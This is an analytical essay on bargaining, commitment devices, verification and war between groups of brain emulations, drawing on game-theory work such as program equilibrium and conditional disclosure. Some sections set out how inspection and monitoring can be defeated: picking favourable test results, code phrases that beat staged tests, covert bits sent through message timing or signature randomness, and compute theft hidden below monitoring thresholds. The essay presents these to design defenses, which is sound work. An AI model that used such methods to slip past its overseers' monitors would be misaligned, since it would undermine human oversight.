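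Private information may not be the main reason leaders disagree about their chances, though. Fearon would expect rational leaders to become less confident of winning when an opponent refuses to back down, since the opponent may know something they don't, but he says he can't find one clear instance of this in any international crisis. Leaders may interpret a complicated situation differently, and emulations of humans would start with the same weakness.

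### Proving strength without exposing a weak point

If B could prove its strength, A would offer 45 units to a strong B and 15 to a weak one. Either type would accept, and this cause of war would disappear. B might let inspectors count its hardware and test its hackers, but A would have to check how B chose the evidence. Suppose a mediocre hacker passes a test one time in ten. If B privately tests twenty of them, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will pass, and B can then show A only that result.

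Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a similar problem, in which one party publicly commits to an experiment but can also run others in private and report only the results it likes. If that party could gain from picking its results, and the audience is uncertain enough about how many experiments it can run, the party can't persuade as well as one limited to the public experiment. An honest B might therefore want A to choose both the test and the saved states, so that A has no reason to suspect B of picking results.

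Even true disclosures can be selective. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) considers a cautious player who judges each option by its worst possible result. In one example, the opponent truthfully commits to a later move, which makes one option look safer. The player chooses that option, and the opponent's payoff rises from 2 to 3.

A strong B may also have little reason to reveal its strength. Once B proved it was strong, A would give it 45 units, the same amount B already expects from fighting, so A would keep everything they saved by avoiding war. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines this kind of situation, in which a party that learns the other's type can then offer it only the worst terms it would accept. If disclosure caused B even a small loss, B would refuse.

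A could encourage B to disclose its strength by promising it 50 units if it proves it is strong. If B has a one-in-three chance of being strong, A can expect 65 units from making the low offer without disclosure. With disclosure and the promise, A would keep 50 units if B is strong and 85 if B is weak, an average of about 73. A strong B would gain 5 units and a weak B would lose nothing. But A could go back to offering 45 once B had opened its archive, so B needs the promise to be binding before it does so.

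Disclosure can weaken B's bargaining position and also make B more vulnerable to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country with a weak point in one of two places. Its rival would gain by attacking the right place but would lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it doesn't attack while the two seem equally likely. Inspectors who came to measure the country's strength would also discover the weak point. If the rival thinks the chance that the country is strong is low enough, a strong country will keep the inspectors out and fight.

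For emulations, one solution might be for B to reveal its strength but not its weak point. A's inspector could examine B's archive inside Hanson's safe and report only "strong" or "weak".

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a more general solution called conditional disclosure. Each side sets up a device that checks the other side's device before deciding what to reveal and what to do. For example, B's device might open the archive only if A's device was committed to offering 50 units if B was strong and to leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, B's device would reveal nothing and fight. A could then expect only 45 units on average, compared with about 73 if it made the commitment, so A would do better to commit.

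They prove that such devices can make a very wide range of outcomes stable. An outcome has to be possible and give each side, whatever its private information, at least as much as it could secure if the other side were trying to punish it. These outcomes include every efficient one, meaning one that couldn't be improved for one side without making the other worse off. But the devices don't guarantee that the sides will reach an efficient outcome. In the earlier example, even war meets the condition, so A and B would still have to agree on which peaceful outcome they wanted.

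The result assumes that neither side can fake its private information or escape its device's decisions. Both sides must also start with the same beliefs about how likely each type of opponent is, and both must trust a shared source of random numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current human institution or AI system is transparent enough, or can commit strongly enough, to meet this standard.

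In the simplest version of their proof, a device cooperates only if the other device is exactly the one specified, so a harmless difference could prevent an agreement. They therefore designed a program that checks what the other program would do. To avoid an endless loop of programs checking each other, it sometimes cooperates without checking. If it does this 1 percent of the time, the other side can gain by cheating, but at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

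They also suggest a way for AI agents to inspect each other safely. Each would put a copy of itself into the same sealed box, where the copies could read each other's code but report only what their devices had decided. If a copy tried to send out anything the other side had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents. Emulations could use a similar box, but a promise would be harder to find in a brain than in ordinary code. The promise would be easier to check if it were in a separate program that controlled the disputed hardware.

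### Whether copying makes it easier to share

Fearon doubts that many disputes are over things that can't be divided. One side can pay the other, they can take turns, or they can draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without fighting.

Emulations could share some things that humans can't. If two of them wanted the last block of 20,000 chips and it could run only one at a time, they could take turns, each paused while the other ran. Each would miss some of what happened in the outside world, but neither would have to die. They could also copy anything that exists as a file, such as a library or a set of designs. If two groups wanted the same emulated surgeon, and she agreed, each could have a copy of her.

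Sharing copies doesn't help when a thing is valuable because the other side lacks it. Suppose A and B are fighting over an archive of hacking methods that is worth 40 units to a group that has it alone, but only 10 to each group if both have it. If A would win with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 5 units by fighting, A can expect 19 from a fight and B can expect 11. Both would rather fight than share copies. Both would do better still if A took the archive and paid B between 11 and 21 units. But B could secretly keep a copy, and A would have no way to prove that B hadn't.

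Sometimes the thing in dispute is hard to divide for social reasons. The immediate issue before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was which prince would become king of Spain. Fearon notes that the candidates could in principle have alternated every few years, but this would have broken so many conventions that it was politically unworkable. The same might be true of two copies of a man who both want to go home to his wife. If she is an emulation too, somebody could copy her, but both men and both copies of her might hate the idea.

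Drawing lots would work even for the two groups that each need 80 units to avoid bankruptcy. A lottery could give A all 100 units with probability 0.6 and otherwise give them to B. Each would have the same chance of survival as in a war, and neither would suffer the losses of fighting. But if B lost the lottery, it would face certain bankruptcy unless it went to war, which would still give it a 40 percent chance of survival. For this sort of reason, Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war. A and B would need something to make the loser accept the result.

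## Making an agreement binding and checking that it is kept

If A and B draw lots for the 100 units, the loser will gain by breaking its promise. Humans usually rely on courts to enforce such promises, but two rival powers may have no court above them. But emulations run on computers, and a computer will carry out an instruction even after the people who gave it regret it. Game theorists have studied an idealised form of this, in which players hand their decisions to programs that can read each other's code before acting.

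### Programs that cooperate with their own copies

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his game, two players each submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If player A submits anything else, player B's program defects, and A gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium.

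Even a selfish causal decision theorist, who would defect against its own copy, could submit this program. Its choice of program affects what the other player's program does, so it no longer has to treat the other player's move as fixed.

However, the equilibrium is fragile. Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, that one extra space would break it. Writing "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", which means the same thing, would also break it. Looser comparisons can accept programs that will defect. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched each other for particular words. He thought that the winner had contained such words and defected anyway.

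### Programs that prove or simulate

Barasz and co-authors used logic instead of comparing texts in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

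Two programs will both cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Under the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, the system can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this from the text of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both cooperate, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that this still works when each program searches only proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough.

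An extra space in the other program's code no longer matters, but the program will also cooperate with a program that always cooperates, and so get 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and co-authors dealt with this in a variant called PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that can cooperate without proving anything about the other player's program. With a small probability, ε, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's choice. If both players submit this program, each simulation may start another, but each also has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating. Every program further up then copies that choice, so both players cooperate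 and get 3. With ε = 0.1, the chain averages 0.9/0.1 = 9 simulations, although about one chain in eight has twenty or more. DiGiovanni and Clifton later adapted the program for players with private information.

A player that always defects against this program gets 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.4. It would do better to cooperate and get 3. But with these payoffs, the other player can gain from occasional defection if ε is above one third. At ε = 0.4, for example, a player that cooperates five times in six averages slightly more than 3.

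*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that simulating programs and proof-based programs also cooperate with each other, even if their programmers never communicated. PrudentBot also cooperates with them if it isn't too strict. If ε is 0.1, for example, it can require at most a 90 percent chance that the other program would punish a defector. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects against all of them.

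Simulation is harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.9, every simulation starts 1.8 more on average, and the number of simulations grows without limit. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by having the programs read the depth of the chain of simulations from a shared list of random numbers. Without a shared list, a player can sometimes get away with rare cheating, because the other two run separate simulations and may not both catch it, so they can't punish it together.

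### Experiments with readable strategies

People who wrote such programs by hand had trouble making use of each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where every program received its opponent's source code, the top three finishers ignored the code and played at random. Language models can now do some of the reading. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as "approximate interpreters", though their readings lack the certainty of a proof.

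In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had twelve language models read 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and judge whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with the programs' revealing names hidden. Newer models may do better. But most of the people who wrote these programs had no reason to disguise what their code did, whereas an enemy would.

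Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had AI agents write programs to play against each other, and told some of the agents to deceive where it would help. The deceivers did not do substantially better than their opponents. Since every agent ran on the same model, the experiment can't show how well a skilled deceiver would do against an agent less able to understand its program.

In Glass's game, each player's strategy is a short text in plain English rather than code. One player reads the other's text and either shares a sum equally or takes it all, and a language model determines which choice the reader's strategy implies. Among nine strategies, the best was to share with anyone who would share in return. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. Glass chose the nine himself, and seven of them were conditional, so the ranking partly depends on which strategies he included.

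When two players both follow his winning rule, sharing and taking are equally consistent with it. The language model chose sharing, but two suspicious governments might choose taking.

### Why an emulated brain is not such a program

Kovarik (2024) notes that it is generally easy to copy an AI agent, erase its memory or inspect its source code. Reading an emulation to predict what it will do would be much harder.

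B can check that two negotiators are identical by comparing the hashes of their saved states. That would satisfy the condition in Tennenholtz's program, but the program cooperates because it contains an instruction to cooperate with its copy. A brain contains no such instruction, so two identical negotiators may both defect.

Proof is even less feasible, because nobody knows how to prove anything useful about what petabytes of brain state will do. Cooper and colleagues say that proofs may be impossible even for a large neural network. Glass calls formal verification of a general program written by an adversary "hopeless in practice". Anyone attempting a proof about a negotiator would also first have to define breaking a treaty in terms of neurons.

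Simulation doesn't require anyone to understand the brain. Suppose B's computers run a fresh copy of A's negotiator, ask it whether A will keep to the terms, and then do whatever it says A will do. Only B is simulating, so there is no endless loop of each side simulating the other. If A's negotiator knows the arrangement and its answer also binds A, it is choosing between a payoff of 3 if both sides cooperate and 1 if neither does, so even a selfish negotiator would cooperate. Simulating an hour of its thought would take 12 minutes and cost about $8,000.

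But A's real negotiator may not do what the simulated one did. A could give the real one a code phrase, as it could to defeat a staged test. And a treaty requires A to keep cooperating for years, while the simulation covers one hour.

A and B could avoid these difficulties by putting the promise into a small, separate program that controls something they both want. If the program were only a few hundred lines long, they could both read all of it and use attestation to check that the right version was running. The fragility of Tennenholtz's program would hardly matter, because they could agree on the exact text before either of them installed it.

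### Commitments in the hardware around a mind

Suppose A and B agree that neither will run more than 50 emulations. Their chips could refuse to start an emulation without a signature that requires two parts of a key, one held by each side. The simplest way to divide the key is for a trusted device to pick a random number of the same length, give that number to A, and give B the key combined with it bit by bit. Either part alone looks random. Some signature schemes let the two sides sign together without assembling the whole key, so neither can keep a copy of it.

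Joint keys give each side a veto, which B could abuse by refusing to let A restart its people after an accident. The two sides could give a third key to a neutral party and require any two of the three keys, but then A and the neutral party could overrule B. Joint keys work much better for controlling chips than for locking up information. If A encrypts its archive of hackers under a joint key, B can't tell whether A has kept an unencrypted copy.

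A deposit, or escrow, could deter cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator. Suppose the player loses a deposit D with probability d if it cheats, and with probability f, through a false alarm, if it doesn't. Cheating then leaves the player worse off on average if (d − f) × D is greater than 2.

| Chance of losing the deposit after cheating | Chance of losing it while honest | Deposit must exceed | Honest side's average payoff at that deposit |
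|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 2.2 | 2.98 |
| 50% | 5% | 4.4 | 2.78 |
| 10% | 1% | 22 | 2.78 |
| 10% | 5% | 40 | 1.00 |

If detection is poor and false alarms are common, an honest A does no better than it would if both sides always defected, so a large deposit can't make up for bad inspection. If A's lost deposit went to B, B would profit from faking a violation, so the program should destroy the deposit or pay it to someone with no part in the decision. A also must not be able to recover the deposit by winning a war.

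The software running A's negotiator could also enforce resets, using a timer to end each copy on schedule and start the next from a saved state whose hash both sides had signed. If A changed the software to skip a reset, B's next attestation check would show the change. This settles who controls the resets for the negotiator on that machine, but it does nothing about a leader whom A runs elsewhere.

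Both sides also need to decide in advance how these arrangements end. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. When a paper treaty lapses, each side regains its freedom to act, but if a software treaty lapsed without instructions for the keys and deposits, half of A's hardware might stay locked.

A program can enforce only what it can detect. It can check signatures, clocks and hashes, but it can't determine whether a team of hackers is repairing A's defences or planning a raid on B, so B needs inspectors to find out.

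### When inspection exposes targets

Inspectors who check whether B is complying may also learn how to attack it. Suppose A and B have agreed on 50 units each. A expects only 45 from a war, as before, so it keeps the agreement. B then admits A's inspectors, who find out where it keeps its backups and how it powers them. If this raises A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.85, A can expect 70 units from an attack, so it now does better by attacking than by keeping the agreement, even though B was complying.

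The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is the need for monitoring that reveals enough to show compliance but not so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. They find evidence of this in the disputes over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

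Unlike human inspectors, emulated ones could forget what they have seen. Shulman builds on this in a plan for two governments that distrust each other, each staffed by copies from its own superorganism. Copies from both sides would form joint teams. An open-source program would protect each team from tampering, and all team members could examine the incoming sensory feeds. Each member would have an independent way to alert the outside world to a violation. All messages would be short and public, and the teams would regularly return to their saved states. Shulman describes the plan in a single paragraph, so most of the engineering remains to be done.

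### Testing Shulman's inspectors

In a mixed team, A doesn't have to trust B's inspectors, because A's own inspectors are there too. A owns the saved states of its inspectors and can test them as thoroughly as it likes. But a team of ten would need 200,000 chips, a tenth of the capacity at B's declared site.

Shulman imagines monitors who observe and test every citizen. Assigning each resident two inspectors, one from each side, would use two-thirds of all computing capacity. Random checks would use less. If inspectors watched a random 5 percent of one side's emulations each day, they would have a 95 percent chance of seeing any particular one within 60 days. Random checks would also leave a smaller monitoring system for a tyrant to take over. Shulman warns that copies with stable loyalties could staff an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

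The open-source program lets both sides look for back doors, but it also lets B's hackers look for mistakes. If the team works on B's territory, B can try to exploit those mistakes in private, on hardware in its own building. The program should therefore be small enough for both sides to check every line. That may be possible for the part that guards the keys and messages, but it will be hard for software that runs ten human brains across 200,000 chips.

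Shared feeds prevent B from showing one scene to A's inspectors and another to its own, but B could still show them all the same false scene. To prevent that, the cameras and power meters would need signing keys and tamper-proof seals, and the inspectors would have to choose where to put the devices. The feeds would also have to go only to the inspection team. If A's government could watch them, it would learn where B's backups were, and erasing the inspectors' memories would not keep the locations secret.

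Even a short message can reveal the location of a secret archive. If the Earth's surface is divided into squares 100 metres across, 36 bits are enough to identify one of them. An inspector that could choose the minute, but not the hour, of its daily report could send nearly 6 bits a day through the timing, and so reveal the location within a week. If it saw the archive every day, it would not need to remember what it had already sent, because it could use the date to work out which part of the location to send next.

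Even a message with fixed wording can carry hidden information. In *The History of Subliminal Channels* (1998), the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons describes an American plan from the 1970s to let the Soviet Union count the missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed digital signatures, and Simmons realised that the signatures could contain hidden data. Ten bits would have been enough to identify a single silo. Shulman's inspectors should therefore have no choice over the wording or timing of their messages, or over any random number in the signature.

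The alarms have to work even if B cuts the cable. The team can send a signed "all clear" at a fixed time each day, with every member contributing part of the signature. Any member can raise the alarm by withholding its part, and B gains nothing by blocking the message because silence counts as an alarm. This also leaves an inspector very little room to hide a code in the message, since an inspector can change it only by raising a false alarm.

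False alarms would be common, however. If each of ten inspectors wrongly raised the alarm once in a thousand days, the chance of at least one false alarm in 250 days would be 92 percent. An alarm should therefore lead to a second inspection before any punishment. The second team should be different people, because fresh copies of the first team, given the same feeds, could repeat the mistake.

The resets only solve the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe if nothing else leaves the building. The hardware might still hold traces of what the inspectors saw, so A must not take it home. Resets also hide slow changes. If B increases its computing capacity by 2 percent a month, no inspector will notice the daily change, but after a year B will have 27 percent more. The team could pass a few approved figures, such as the number of chips, to its successors, as long as B accepted that those figures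 might leak.

Shulman makes one exception to the secrecy, which is that the monitors' information could be used to punish the inspected country for a violation. This would deter B from cheating, but it would also give A a reason to invent a violation, because a false alarm could release the location of B's backups. The treaty should therefore keep the information locked until a second inspection has confirmed the violation, and A should not be the one who decides whether to release it.

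### When commitments serve threats

A device that makes A keep a promise can also make A carry out a threat. Suppose A demands 10 units from B and threatens to destroy 30 units of B's hardware if B refuses. Attacking would leave A 5 units worse off. If A is selfish and has made no binding commitment, B can safely refuse, because A would only lose by attacking. But if A has installed a program that attacks automatically when B refuses, B must choose between losing 10 units and losing 30, so it hands over the 10.

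B could protect itself by committing first. If its software made such payments impossible, and A knew this, A would lose 5 by carrying out the threat and gain nothing. Filan's interview with Oesterheld mentions a human version, a government's rule that it doesn't negotiate with terrorists. The commitment doesn't protect B if A installs its program and B blocks payment before either learns what the other has done. The attack then goes ahead, and B loses 30 and A loses 5.

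Threats can also enforce an unfair agreement. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria, like DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices, can support any payoffs that leave each player at least as well off as under punishment, provided the players could produce them by choosing independently. Oesterheld gives the example of one player who always cooperates while the other cooperates only 60 percent of the time. With the usual payoffs, the first averages 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first accepts this because the second player's program would otherwise always defect, leaving the first with 1. The first would still have no reason to leave if the second cooperated just over a third of the time. Oesterheld has "very mixed feelings" about this theorem, which game theorists often welcome, because it allows so many bad outcomes.

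A and B might also race to commit to their demands. War would give A 45 units and B 25, and without commitments they might settle on 60 for A and 40 for B. If A can lock in a demand for 70 and B a demand for 50, each must decide whether to do so without knowing what the other has done. If only one locks in its demand, the other gives in. If both do, they fight. In one equilibrium, each locks in its demand two-thirds of the time, so they fight 44 percent of the time. Each then averages about 7 units less than under the 60–40 settlement. If the demands were 74 and 54, the chance of war would be 87 percent. In other equilibria, one side always gives in, but each wants the other to be that side.

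The two sides could require their programs to settle on a 60–40 split if the demands clash. That would remove the danger of war, but the sides would first have to agree on the split, and each would have reason to bargain hard over it.

The two sides could also forbid devices that either can lock on its own. A joint key is fairly safe because A can't use it without B's agreement. A ban on one-sided devices would also rule out B's protection against blackmail, unless the treaty made an exception for programs that can only refuse a payment. The ban would be somewhat easier for inspectors to enforce because a threat works only if the other side knows about it. But A could build its device in secret and reveal it as soon as it was ready.

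## Protecting an agreement against theft, surprise attack and shifts of power

A and B may both prefer their treaty to war but still be afraid to rely on it. Either might attack without warning, steal the other's computers or people, or grow until it no longer needs the other's consent.

### When striking first pays

So far, the odds of winning haven't depended on who starts the war. Now suppose that A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does, and that each side loses 15 units by fighting. By striking first, A can expect 0.75 × 100 − 15 = 60 units. B wins with probability 0.6 if it strikes first, so it can expect 45. No division of the 100 units can give both sides as much as they expect from striking first, because that would take 105.

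No division works when the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined losses from war. Here the advantage is 35 percentage points, worth 35 units, and the losses are 30 units. If emulations can easily be restored from backups, they lose less in a war, so a much smaller advantage is enough to rule out a division. If each side would lose only 2 units, any advantage above 4 points is enough. A would then demand 73 of the 100 units available, and B would demand 58. In the war that Shulman describes, whoever strikes first wins outright, so the advantage is 100 points.

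Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that both sides would prefer some divisions to fighting, but neither can commit to them. Suppose A and B agree that A gets 57.5 units and B gets 42.5. If both attack at once, A wins with probability 0.575. Each cell lists A's expected result first.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 57.5, 42.5 | 25, 45 |
| **A attacks** | 60, 10 | 42.5, 27.5 |

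This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains 2.5 units if it attacks while its rival waits, and loses 17.5 if it waits while its rival attacks.

A deposit of 3 units, which a side forfeits if it starts a war, would outweigh the temptation to attack a peaceful rival. But A would still attack if it thought there was more than about a 3 percent chance that B was about to. With a deposit of 10 units, A would wait unless it thought the chance was above 50 percent. With a deposit above 17.5 units, A would wait however strongly it suspected B. Whoever holds the deposits would have to establish who attacked, which is hard if hackers worked through a third party's computers.

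### Spreading out the hardware

Backing up minds makes war less destructive but does little to reduce the advantage of a surprise attack, because a saved state can't fight without a computer. Dispersing the computers does reduce that advantage. Suppose the advantage is proportional to the share of the defender's hardware that a first strike can reach, and is 35 points when the strike can reach all of it. If war would destroy 15 points of value for each side, a peaceful division is possible as long as a strike can reach no more than 86 percent of the hardware. The limit falls to 11 percent if war would destroy only 2 points for each side.

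The speed of light limits how far apart one emulation's chips can be. Under the 2026 hardware estimate, an emulation running at five times human speed has 9 microseconds in each step for its chips to exchange signals. Light travels about 1.8 kilometres through optical fibre in that time, so the whole emulation has to fit within roughly that distance. At human speed, it could spread over nearly 18 kilometres. B could still divide its 2 million chips among 100 distant sites, with one emulation at each.

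If all 100 sites run the same software, a single flaw could let an attacker into all of them, however far apart they are. If half of them ran independently written software, a single flaw would expose only half the hardware, and the advantage of surprise would fall to 17.5 points. That would be low enough to protect the agreement if each side loses 15 units in a war, but far too high if each loses only 2.

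A and B might also agree to leave each other's archives alone, as armies agree to spare hospitals. Goldstein worries that AI systems and humans would lack focal points for such limits. Focal points are similarities that each side expects the other to respect, such as both having cities and civilians. But emulations would remember the human rules, and both groups would have archives. Sparing the archives would also make war less frightening, however. In the earlier example, a 5 percent risk of permanent destruction added 15 units to each side's expected cost of war, and this rule would remove that deterrent.

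### Stealing computing time

Bombing a data centre destroys the chips the attacker wants, but a hacker can erase the emulations running there and use the chips. Successful theft is therefore a way of fighting that destroys very little, so it leaves the two sides a very narrow range of deals that both would prefer to fighting. This helps explain why Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between human powers if computing time is easy to steal.

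The science-fiction forum thread *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* mentions a scenario called "The Attacker Always Wins". In such a world, theft could feed on itself. For example, a gang of emulations that runs entirely on stolen chips might steal enough each subjective month for every ten members to run an eleventh. At five times human speed, the gang would double about every 44 days. But it would shrink if owners recovered 12 percent of the stolen chips each subjective month. A modest improvement in security could therefore be enough to stop theft from taking over the economy.

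People already steal computing time. The Belfer Center's *Zero Botnets* describes botnets, which are networks of infected computers under someone else's control. But scattered home computers would be too slow to be much use for running an emulation. If signals took 20 milliseconds to cross the internet at every step, the emulation would run at about 1/200 of human speed. A thief would need chips in a data centre, where the owner can cut the power after noticing the theft.

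A thief might escape notice by taking a little from every machine. One percent of the memory on B's 2 million chips equals the full memory of 20,000 chips, enough for one emulation by the central estimate. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's strictest checks would still leave room for hidden work using about 6 percent of capacity, enough for six emulations. B's own staff could look more closely than a treaty inspector, but they might see nothing wrong if the thief had also taken over their monitoring software.

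### Whether emulation should come early, and in the open

Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If the first emulation needs a large part of a data centre, other people have time to respond before there are thousands of them. If it arrives after chips have become abundant, its owner might start a large population at once. The world's 20.2 million AI chips could run about 1,000 emulations, and a hundred times as many chips could run about 100,000.

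This advice may be hard to follow. The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect emulations soon. They thought that emulations, if they ever came, would probably come in the distant future, after artificial general intelligence, or both, and that AI could speed up their arrival. By then there might be a great deal of hardware, and a contributor to the same forum thread suggests that a highly competent AI would probably find emulations fairly easy to hack.

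An early emulation would run on slower chips, but it might be easier to steal if people are still learning to protect computers. Waiting would give them time to improve computer security and the institutions that enforce property rights. But security may not improve, because attackers will be learning too.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would be more emulations at the start. Many people's scans might already be in storage when neuroscientists completed the model, so the first person emulated wouldn't have the new economy to themselves. Eckersley and Sandberg call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario than the one about timing.

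Their advice on openness depends on how secure computers can be. If owners can keep their computers secure, publishing the technology should make it safer, presumably because more groups could start at about the same time and more people could look for flaws. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may be more dangerous, since anyone who stole a mind would also have the software to run it. They cite arguments that computers can be made secure enough, so they tentatively favour open science and open-source code.

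### Why thieves would want a mind

A stolen mind is useful as a worker only if the thief can afford to run it. At the prices in the 2026 estimate, running a stolen engineer would cost about $8,000 per subjective hour, so few thieves would steal one for its labor. If the price fell to $10, a thief could staff a whole company with copies from one stolen file.

A rival would have other reasons to steal B's negotiator, even at today's prices. It could question copies about B's plans and the worst terms B would accept. It could also practice persuading them. If an hour's attempt has one chance in a thousand of winning the negotiator over, a thousand attempts on separate copies have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The attempts would cost about $8 million, and the successful approach would probably work on the real negotiator too, if the negotiator hadn't changed much since the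 theft.

The rival could even pass the copy off as the real negotiator. Its hash would match, and the copy would believe that it worked for B. So B should never rely on a hash, or on a password that the negotiator remembers, to prove who is speaking. The keys that sign B's messages should stay in B's hardware, and B should be able to cancel them after a theft.

A copy could also serve as a hostage. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of specialists in preserving people for possible revival, mentions the danger of having your mind run on a system controlled by someone who may not have your interests at heart. It adds that this might be more worrying to people who think the emulation would be them. B's leader might refuse to pay a ransom for a copy she thought of as a stranger, but give up a great deal for one she thought of as herself.

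B can recover stolen chips, but can never be sure it has recovered every copy of a stolen file. The file's size gives B some protection by slowing the theft. At 100 gigabits a second, 5 petabytes would take four to five days to leave the building, or about 15 months if B limited outgoing traffic to 1 gigabit a second. But that limit would also prevent B from sending fresh backups to distant archives over the same line. B might have to carry them on disks, which thieves could also steal.

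More archives protect better against destruction but give thieves more places to look. Suppose thieves have a 1 percent chance each year of robbing any one archive, and a war would have a 10 percent chance of destroying any one archive, independently of the others. B could store an encrypted copy of the mind in each of its five archives and split the key into five pieces, any three of which are enough to decrypt a copy.

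| How B stores the mind | Chance of theft in a year | Chance of losing it in a war |
|---|---|---|
| One unencrypted copy | 1% | 10% |
| Five unencrypted copies | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| Five encrypted copies, key split among the archives | 0.001% | 0.9% |

Splitting the key protects well against both dangers, but only for minds in storage. A running emulation has to be in memory in a usable form, so B must still protect the machines that run it. The calculation also assumes that attacks are independent, so it would greatly understate the risk if one corrupt employee had access to three archives.

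### When one side is growing faster

Security can't protect a treaty if one side becomes strong enough to ignore it. The rising side can't credibly promise to keep the treaty once it is stronger, and this commitment problem gives the declining side a reason to attack while it still can. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* calls such an attack a preventive war.

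A two-period example illustrates Powell's argument. The disputed capacity is worth 100 units in each period. B would win a war today with probability 0.7, but A is growing stronger. Each side loses 10 units by fighting, and the winner of a war today takes both periods' output. B can therefore expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 units from attacking now.

A could try to keep the peace by letting B have everything in the first period, which is worth 100. Suppose B's chance of winning then falls to 0.2. B could expect only 10 from fighting in the second period, so if A sets the terms, it need offer only 10, and peace gives B 110 in total. A might promise more, but it could get 70 by fighting, so B shouldn't believe any promise that leaves A with less. B can therefore count on at most 30 in the second period, which makes peace worth at most 130 to B, no more than war.

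| B's later chance of winning | B's total from peace if A sets the later terms | Most that B can credibly get from peace | B's total from war now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 140 | 160 | 130 |
| 30% | 120 | 140 | 130 |
| 20% | 110 | 130 | 130 |
| 10% | 100 | 120 | 130 |

If B's chance of winning falls only to 50 percent, peace is better for B whoever sets the terms. If it falls to 30 percent, whether peace is better for B depends on the terms. If it falls to 10 percent, no believable promise can prevent the war.

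Powell's general condition is that the side losing power attacks if the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side receives as much as it could secure by fighting. In the example, B can secure 130 of the 200 units today and A can secure 50, so the surplus is 20. If B's later chance is 10 percent, A will be able to secure 80, 30 more than today. This shift exceeds the surplus, so B attacks.

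Powell also considers a dispute with endless rounds, in which power shifts once, after the first round. If both sides are patient, war follows when the shift exceeds d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. The shift must exceed about 43 percentage points if war destroys 30 percent of the prize, but only about 4 points if it destroys 4 percent. By reducing what war destroys, backups could therefore lead groups to fight over shifts in power that they would otherwise tolerate.

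The shift also has to be fast to make war the better choice for B. Suppose B cares equally about each of the next ten years, has a 0.7 chance of winning a war now, and expects war to permanently destroy a tenth of the capacity. War now is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.3 years of full use to B. If B's chance of winning drops to 0.2 after one year, peace can give B at most 3.5 years of full use. If the drop comes after five years, A can let B have everything until then, and peace can be worth up to 6.4 years.

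According to Reason, Hanson's baseline forecast is that an emulation economy would at least double every month, while today's world economy doubles about every 15 years. If each group's chance of winning equals its share of their combined capacity, A must grow 9.3 times relative to B to reduce B's chance from 0.7 to 0.2. If B does not grow, this takes just over three months when A doubles every month, and 48 years when A doubles every 15 years. If B doubles every 33 days and A every 30, B's chance still falls to 0.2 in less than three years. Rapid growth also makes the early years a small part of the total, so it would be harder for A to compensate B in advance.

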